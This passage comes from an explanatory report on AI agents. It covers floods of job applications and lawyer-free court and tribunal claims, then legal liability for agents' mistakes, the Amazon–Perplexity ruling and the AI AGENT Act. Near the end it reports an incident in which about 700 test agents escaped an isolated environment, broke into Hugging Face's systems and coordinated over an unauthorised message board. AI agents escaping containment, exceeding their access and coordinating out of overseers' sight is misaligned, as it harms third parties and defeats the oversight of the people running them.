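| Value of a more tailored application | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation on the website | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The dollar values show how much a worker would have had to cut their price to improve their chances by the same amount. They compare applicants one standard deviation apart, and the values in the last column are from March to July 2024.

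Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time to write. Employers instead relied more on reputation, which is hard on newcomers who have no ratings yet.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost jobs to cheaper competitors, and average wages fell by 5%. The total gain from hiring fell by only 1%. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid less, so the harm fell mainly on able workers. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in the real market still place some value on tailored applications.

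### Employers respond with AI

Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a cycle in which applicants use AI to send more applications, recruiters use automated filters to cope, and applicants then feel they need AI to get past the filters. Some recruiters also distrust applications that match the job description too closely, so a careful applicant may come under suspicion.

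*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI screening tools favour some models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant could therefore lose an interview because of the app they used to write their application. If everyone used the same model, that disadvantage would disappear, but employers would still be no better at telling applicants apart.

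Applications also become less useful to employers when some applicants can polish them better than others. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows mathematically that as these differences grow, the best hiring rule comes closer to ignoring what applicants write and looking only at their qualifications and work history. Equally good agents might help, because employers could then allow for the polish that everyone had. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong records directly and giving some of the others a second chance based on what they write.

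### More people go to court without a lawyer

For about twenty years, roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, even though filing a case costs $405. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more people sued without a lawyer.

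The increase was largest in cases where the main task is to set out the facts clearly, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. There was almost no increase in patent and securities fraud cases. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that the share of people suing without a lawyer rose little where lawyers were cheap or easy to find. In social security appeals, where the law caps representatives' fees, the share fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. This suggests that people file alone mainly when they can't get affordable help.

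Most of the new cases without lawyers probably came from people who would not otherwise have hired one. Figures in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* imply that there were about 16,000 more cases without lawyers than in 2019, but only about 6,000 fewer cases with lawyers.

Each case also creates more work. By spring 2025, cases without a lawyer averaged 23.3 filings, orders and other entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Cases did not take noticeably longer to finish.

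Shah and Levy ran AI-detection software on 200 complaints from each year, including some written by lawyers. The software detected AI-generated text in one of the 800 complaints from the four years before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that this doesn't prove AI caused the rise. It points out that filings began to recover in 2021, household debts grew, and federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf cut back in 2025. It also argues that the detection software may be unreliable on legal documents. Shah and Levy agree that they can't prove AI caused the rise. But the share of cases without lawyers was still 11.4% in 2023 and then jumped, which fits the spread of AI better than a gradual rise in debt. The federal cutbacks could explain part of the increase in 2025.

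### Did these people win?

People without lawyers hardly ever win outright in federal court, and AI has not changed that. Among cases that ended within 180 days, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and dismissals by a judge rose from 60% to 63%. Georgetown Law suggests that the drop in losses and the rise in settlements may be an improvement. The combined share of losses and dismissals fell only from 79% to 76%.

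In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with other complaints filed without lawyers in the same period. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the rest. The AI-style complaints also came more often from first-time filers, who may have had weaker cases, so the AI drafting may not have caused the higher dismissal rate.

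This result is compatible with the stable overall outcomes. About 14% of the complaints that people drafted without a court form showed signs of AI. If judges dismiss those complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

### A tribunal with 70% more work

The pressure is more visible at the Fair Work Commission, the Australian tribunal that handles disputes over dismissals and working conditions. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), it received 44,039 claims in the ten months to April 2026, about 20% more per month than in the previous year, which had set a record. Its total workload was on course to grow by more than 70% in three years.

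*President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026) infers that AI is the main cause of the rise in workload. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the job market, but stopped doing so around the time AI tools became popular. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that the commission presented senators with preliminary research, which found that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and similar cases used AI. A 70% rise means that about 41% of the current workload is additional, which is within that range. But the additional cases and the cases involving AI need not be the same, because many people who used AI would have filed anyway.

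Hatcher, the commission's president, gave ChatGPT a few facts about an imaginary dismissal, and in less than ten minutes it produced a claim and a largely invented witness statement, Dynamic Business reports. ChatGPT also suggested compensation of $15,000 to $40,000, an estimate that might persuade someone with a hopeless case to file.

Sadnan Khan, a former employee of the supermarket Aldi, filed a hopeless case. He needed six months' service to claim unfair dismissal and was three days short when Aldi told him he was losing his job. His AI-drafted documents used the wrong date to calculate his service. Staff raised the problem within two days, and the member deciding the case later wrote to him twice, but he kept filing AI-drafted arguments. The commission ordered him to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

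In the same month, a casual lecturer named Greg Baker won the right to a permanent part-time job at Macquarie University. He had no lawyer, while the university had an experienced barrister. An AI tool had first suggested that he could change his status.

### Writing with AI and sending an agent

Most of these data concern text that people produced with AI, not claims that agents filed by themselves. Detection software can't show whether a person or an agent submitted the text, and the Freelancer.com data end before OpenAI released its first consumer agent.

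Baker came closer to delegating the work. He told agents to check every citation each day and to find weaknesses in an argument the university filed late. He says he spent less than two hours on the reply (So, 2026, *Academic credits AI agents with assist in historic Fair Work Commission victory*). But he decided to bring the case and represented himself. He is also a computing academic who paid US$200 a month for ChatGPT, so few claimants could have done the same.

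Agents could increase job applications by much more than AI writing tools have. If an application letter takes 30 minutes to write and 5 to send, a tool that writes it in one minute lets a person send about six times as many in the same time. An agent that also finds the vacancies and sends the letters takes up almost none of the person's time.

A careful agent could also prevent some claims. Khan's case depended on counting six months from a start date, and an agent that counted correctly could have told him not to file. But if he told the agent to file anyway, what he wanted would still differ from what would help him.

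### When more claims are a gain

People who never file may still have good claims. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that the commission's own research found AI lowered the administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that had made some people give up before filing. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a software manager who sued with the help of AI called it "a game changer" for people who speak English as a second language.

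When more people file cases, many more can get something even if the success rate stays the same. In the federal courts, settlements within 180 days in cases without lawyers rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some defendants may have paid what they owed, and others may have settled weak claims because fighting them would have cost more, but the totals don't separate the two.

Whether people with good claims benefit also depends on how many cases the institution can handle. Suppose a tribunal can hear 400 cases a year and receives 300 good claims and 100 bad ones. AI then raises both numbers to 600. If the tribunal can now hear all 1,200 cases, twice as many people get what they are due. If it can still hear only 400 and picks them at random, it hears about 200 good claims, down from 300.

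Officials running a public consultation may want to know how many people hold a view as well as why they hold it. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could overwhelm consultations with agents, but also expect agents to help ordinary citizens draft proposals. Officials could consider an argument once even if a thousand submissions repeat it, so repetition need not keep them from noticing a good point. To know how many people hold the view, they would still have to check whether those submissions came from a thousand people or from one.

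### Whom would each remedy shut out?

Most ways of reducing the flood of job applications, court filings and requests for public services bring back some of the work that AI removed, and that work is harder for some people than for others.

| Remedy | What it could reduce | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each application or claim | Mass filing with little hope of success | People with little money |
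| A cap on applications per person | One person sending hundreds | People with several real grievances, or whom employers often reject |
| Proof of identity | One person posing as many | People without documents, or who fear retaliation |
| An interview | Good letters from unsuitable applicants | People who can't take time off or who speak less well than they write |
| More weight on past work | Reliance on polished text | Newcomers |
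| A decision without a hearing | Time spent in hearings | People who explain themselves better in person |

The $405 fee did not stop the rise in federal cases. A higher fee might, but it would also stop people with good claims and no savings from filing. Refunding the fee for every reasonable claim would be fairer, although claimants would still need to pay it upfront.

In the example with 50 firms, a cap of five applications per person would bring each firm back to ten applications without reducing anyone's chance of a job. The cap works this well because all 100 people have the same prospects. A person who is rejected more often, perhaps because of age or a gap in their work history, may need more than five applications.

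Interviews are harder to automate than cover letters, but an employer with 80 applicants can't interview them all. If it shortlists by qualifications and past work, newcomers lose out before the interview stage.

Australia's Fair Work Commission has considered some of these effects. Since 20 October 2026, it has required anyone who uses AI to prepare a document to disclose this and check the content. Its draft rules required only lawyers and paid agents to link to every case they cited, because people without representation might have trouble adding links. The commission also plans to drop its paper forms for dismissal claims, with exceptions for people who can't use the website. This would save staff time.

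*New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would let Australia's Fair Work Commission decide some cases on paper and restrict people who repeatedly make baseless claims. The restriction would affect few honest claimants, but it might do little to reduce the number of claims, because AI-style complaints in Cohen-Sasson's American data came disproportionately from first-time filers.

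Early contact shuts out almost nobody. In a pilot, commission staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days and settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that this can end many cases quickly. But early contact takes staff time, and Khan's case shows that a claimant can ignore even a prompt and accurate warning.

### Why an agent for everyone would not shorten the queue

Giving all 100 job-seekers equally good agents would not create more jobs, just as equally good agents would not create more tennis courts in London. Every firm would still get 80 applications. Better agents might send more, since each applicant gains by applying more widely whatever the others do. An agent that applied only where its user had a real chance would help the firms, but its user would do worse than people whose agents applied everywhere.

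Employers can use agents to read applications faster, and the Australian commission is developing an AI tool to check workplace agreements. Faster reading doesn't create more jobs for applicants. It could help more with wage claims, because paying one worker what they are owed doesn't reduce what another is owed. American federal courts have little room to speed up in this way, since only Congress can add judges and current guidance bars the use of AI to draft opinions.

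## Can existing law make someone answer for an agent's acts?

Some claims that reach courts will be about the agents themselves. An agent that wastes its user's money can't pay it back, so a person or company must bear the loss. Lawyers disagree about how well existing law can determine who that should be.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl argue that existing legal and technical controls are enough, provided developers keep improving how they train agents. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and expect software to prevent many of them. For example, an agent usually buys through an interface that the shop controls, so the shop can program that interface to reject unwanted orders. They also want agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can prevent mistakes.

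Others see a gap in existing law. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a European think tank, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase. When an agent buys the wrong product, existing rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss among the consumer, the agent's provider and the shop.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The law is clearer about who is bound by an agent's deal than about who pays when the deal is a mistake.

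### Ten chairs or a hundred

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy 10 folding chairs. A shop sells them in packs of 10 for $300, and the agent orders 10 packs, so the user gets 100 chairs and a $3,000 bill.

Software can't make agreements, so it is not the user's agent in the legal sense. Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that it can't be held liable either. But the sale can still bind the user. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two programs can form a contract for the people who use them, even if nobody reviewed what the programs did or the terms they accepted. Stern and Greenwood consider it well settled that AI agents can form contracts this way. The user therefore probably owes $3,000 unless there is a reason to cancel.

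Under the same act, someone who makes an error while dealing with a shop's software can cancel the order if the software gave them no chance to correct it. They must also tell the shop about the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. The rule fits a shopper who types 100 instead of 10. It is unclear whether it applies in this case, where the user gave the right number and the agent made the error. The shop could also argue that its confirmation page offered a chance to correct the order, even though only the agent saw it.

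Ordinary contract law may help if the shop had reason to know about the mistake. An order for 100 chairs to a one-bedroom flat might give a human sales assistant reason to check. If software took the order, a court would have to decide what the shop should have known.

The user's case would be even weaker with Meta's Muse or one of OpenAI's Dots, because both ask for approval before they pay. A user who approved a page showing 100 chairs for $3,000 would struggle to argue that the purchase wasn't theirs.

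In the EU, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. That would solve most of the problem with the chairs, but the right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for a particular date, and businesses don't have it. CERRE also notes that consumers must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, and nobody has settled whether an agent can do this for them. If it can't, the shop may be unable to enforce the sale. This would help the user with 100 chairs, but it would also give shops a good reason to refuse orders from agents.

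### Can the deployer blame the software?

Suppose the shop takes back 90 chairs for a 15% fee of $405, and return shipping costs $195. The user has lost $600 and asks the deployer to cover the loss.

Stern and Greenwood think the company that runs an AI agent may be the user's legal agent, and would then owe the user an agent's duties. To decide this, a court would look at how the user set up the AI agent and which terms they accepted. Some companies already describe themselves as legal agents in their terms, while others may prefer to be independent contractors, who owe less. The user can also weaken their claim. If an AI agent buys 100 chairs and the user keeps them all and rents them out, a court may find that the user ratified the purchase, meaning they approved it afterwards.

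A deployer is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its software acted on its own. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$800.

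The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The case was also simple, because the airline used the chatbot to speak to its own customers and there was no second agent.

California later put this point into law. Under a statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. The statute creates no new claim, so the user with the chairs must still show that somebody broke a contract or was careless.

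### Four parties and one mistake

Several parties may have contributed to the order. Perhaps the user had left a $5,000 spending limit in place from an earlier job, and the deployer had no check for unusual quantities. The shop had shown the pack size only in a photograph, and the model, which another company had trained, misread the listing.

A court could divide the $600 loss according to each party's share of the fault. If it found the user 20% at fault, the deployer 40%, the model's developer 10% and the shop 30%, they would bear $120, $240, $60 and $180. But working out those percentages would require the agent's records, tests of the model and probably an expert witness, which would cost many times $600. Most users would give up and bear the whole loss.

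A user who loses money may not be able to recover all of it. The deployer's terms may limit how much the deployer owes. The user probably has no contract with the model's developer, and without one, American courts often refuse to award compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

If the shop manipulated the agent, fault would be easier to assign, provided the user could prove the manipulation. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects courts and regulators to struggle to distinguish legitimate advertising to agents from unlawful interference. CERRE notes that EU law protects consumers from manipulative website designs but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that shop for them.

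Fault is even harder to find when two agents cause a loss together. Suppose the shop's agent detects that the buyer's agent responds to the price per chair, and offers 100 chairs at $15 each if it accepts within a minute. The buyer's agent accepts because $15 is half the usual price. The buyer's agent would have bought ten chairs at a posted price, and a human buyer would have ignored the offer. Both companies may be able to show that they tested their agents carefully and that neither agent had failed before. The user would also need both companies' records to find out what happened.

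Preventing the error would cost much less than disputing it afterwards. CERRE proposes building consumers' rights to information, consent and redress into the technical rules that agents and shops use to communicate. For instance, a standard order message could state how many chairs the user wants and how many each pack contains, and the shop's software could reject an order where the numbers don't match.

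### Strict liability, negligence and loyalty

The law could make the deployer responsible in three main ways. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for harm its agent causes, even if the deployer was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a duty of loyalty, it pays if it put its own interests, or someone else's, ahead of the user's.

Suppose one order in 10,000 goes wrong and costs the user $600, an average of 6 cents per order. The deployer could add a check that costs 2 cents per order and prevents half of these mistakes, saving users an average of 3 cents per order. Under a test set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, leaving out the check would be negligent because the check costs less than the harm it prevents. It would not be negligent if the check cost 5 cents per order.

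Once the deployer has added the 2-cent check, mistakes still cost an average of 3 cents per order. Under negligence, the one user in 20,000 whose order goes wrong bears the whole loss. Under strict liability, the deployer bears it and can charge everyone 3 cents more. Nobody then has to prove in court that the check was worthwhile, and the deployer, which has the data, gains by working that out itself.

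Strict liability also has drawbacks. Users who know that the deployer will pay may not bother to lower old spending limits, though making users bear the first $50 of any loss would discourage this. A small deployer might be unable to afford the claims or the insurance, which would leave the market to the largest companies.

The table compares what each rule would reach if the law placed it on the deployer.

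| Harm | Strict liability | Negligence | Duty of loyalty | Would the harm remain if everyone had an equally good agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10 | Yes, if the rule covers financial loss | Yes, if a reasonable check would have caught it | No, nobody had a conflict of interest | Yes |
| An agent buys the more expensive product because the shop pays the deployer | Only if the law treats the bias as a defect | Perhaps, but carelessness is not the real complaint | Yes | Yes |
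| A firm's agent destroys an outsider's data | Yes | Yes, if the deployer was careless | No, the outsider is not the user | Yes |
| Hundreds of agents reserve every restaurant table in town | Hardly, since each agent caused a tiny part of the harm | Hardly, for the same reason | No | Yes |
| A weak agent pays a strong one $9 too much | Probably not, since a poor bargain is not usually a legal injury | Only if the agent was below a reasonable standard | No | No |

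These rules also would not normally help two users whose agents are too inflexible to agree on a sale, because people are generally free to refuse a deal.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies a form of strict liability, so the manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Two of its rules address much of the difficulty in a case with four parties. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove one.

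However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A family could bring a claim if an agent wiped their photographs. The user with 100 chairs has lost only money, and PocketOS, the startup whose database an agent deleted, lost business data, so neither loss would qualify. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

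CERRE wanted the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to settle whether contracts made through agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. It recommended different rules for agents that ask the user to confirm each step and agents that buy on their own. The distinction also matters for strict liability, because a user who saw and approved a mistaken order had a chance to prevent it.

### May a shop refuse a customer's agent?

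If a shop blocks an agent from buying, the user has no purchase to enforce. Amazon has spent a year trying to keep other companies' agents out of its shop, and its case against Perplexity has produced the most important American ruling so far on who is acting when an agent acts.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's shop, but the assistant still used it, without the signal that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge barred the assistant from the shop while the case continued, after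 indicating that the decision was close.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, while Perplexity's servers never communicate with them directly. He reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no other federal appeals court had considered how the hacking law applies to AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10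 September.

The ruling is narrow and does not give users a general right to send an agent. Smith noted that Amazon can still control access through the terms its customers accept. He also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, or under the hacking law if different facts emerged.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September it blocked Meta's Muse and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

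The hacking law could also apply differently to Muse than to Comet. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, so its requests presumably come from computers that Meta runs. A court might therefore find that Meta itself gains access.

An older legal claim, for interference with property, is harder to use against shopping agents. Pattison and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which a court stopped a company whose software caused about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003 California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel over unwanted emails because they had not damaged or impaired its computers. One shopper's agent would rarely damage or impair a website's computers either.

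For now, an American shop can try to block agents and can hold its customers to terms that forbid them. A customer who agreed to those terms may break them by using an agent, even if the agent's deployer never mentioned the risk.

### Registers, records and the AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill by the American senator Mark Warner, would give users of large platforms the right to use an agent there. Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms and could not favour their own agents. They could demand security measures and shut out malicious agents, but would have to report refusals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

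In return, providers of agents would have to register with the FTC and accept duties to their users. Davis Wright Tremaine lists these as protecting users' data, avoiding self-dealing and foreseeable harm, following instructions, and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Companies could not remove these duties through their terms of service. Providers would also have to keep auditable records as the agent works, and the FTC could remove them from the register or seek penalties.

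A register would help a shop find out who is behind an agent, and records would help a user show that an agent ignored an instruction. Neither determines who pays, so the user with 100 chairs could have a complete record of the mistake and still lose $600. The firm points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide a loss when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

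### Harm done by a loyal agent

The AI AGENT Act reflects the popular idea that the main problem is agents that secretly serve someone else. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue for holding AI agents to the duties of human agents. They expect companies to object that nobody fully understands how these systems make decisions, and reply that this would be an argument against releasing the systems, not against regulating them.

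Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's AI assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than others. People planning a large purchase may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't show that it caused the extra spending. It is also unclear whom a shop's own assistant acts for. If Sparky is Walmart's agent, as a sales assistant would be, a law requiring it to be loyal to shoppers would first have to make them Sparky's principals.

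Even then, a duty of loyalty to the user does not protect the people the agent deals with. An agent that floods an office with claims or hoards restaurant tables may still be loyal to its user. The duty could even discourage deployers from preventing this behaviour, because their users would get less as a result. Human agents can be personally liable to the people they injure and must obey the law whatever their principal wants, which limits their loyalty. People harmed by an AI agent need a claim against the company or person behind it. Owens and Law accept that loyalty duties are probably not enough, and also call for competition enforcement and privacy law.

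A much more serious harm occurred in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, investigators later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it.

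These agents were not acting for a shopper, and Hugging Face was not their principal, so a duty of loyalty to users would not have given it a claim. It might have a claim in negligence if it could show that OpenAI had isolated the test poorly, and under strict liability it would not have to prove that. It also helps that one company ran all 700 agents. If they had belonged to 700 users of several companies, Hugging Face would have had to find out whose agents they were and what each had done. A register would not necessarily have identified them, because agents can break in without first requesting permission.

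One American proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was still a draft as of 4 December. It is unrelated to a bill of the same short name in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), which concerns AI-generated sexual abuse images. Liability for unintended actions could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would fit less well where an agent does what its user intended, such as when a firm has its agent send thousands of claims to an office that can't answer them all. The firm is the obvious defendant in that case, but each claim may be lawful, and a limit set in advance would protect other claimants better than a lawsuit afterwards.
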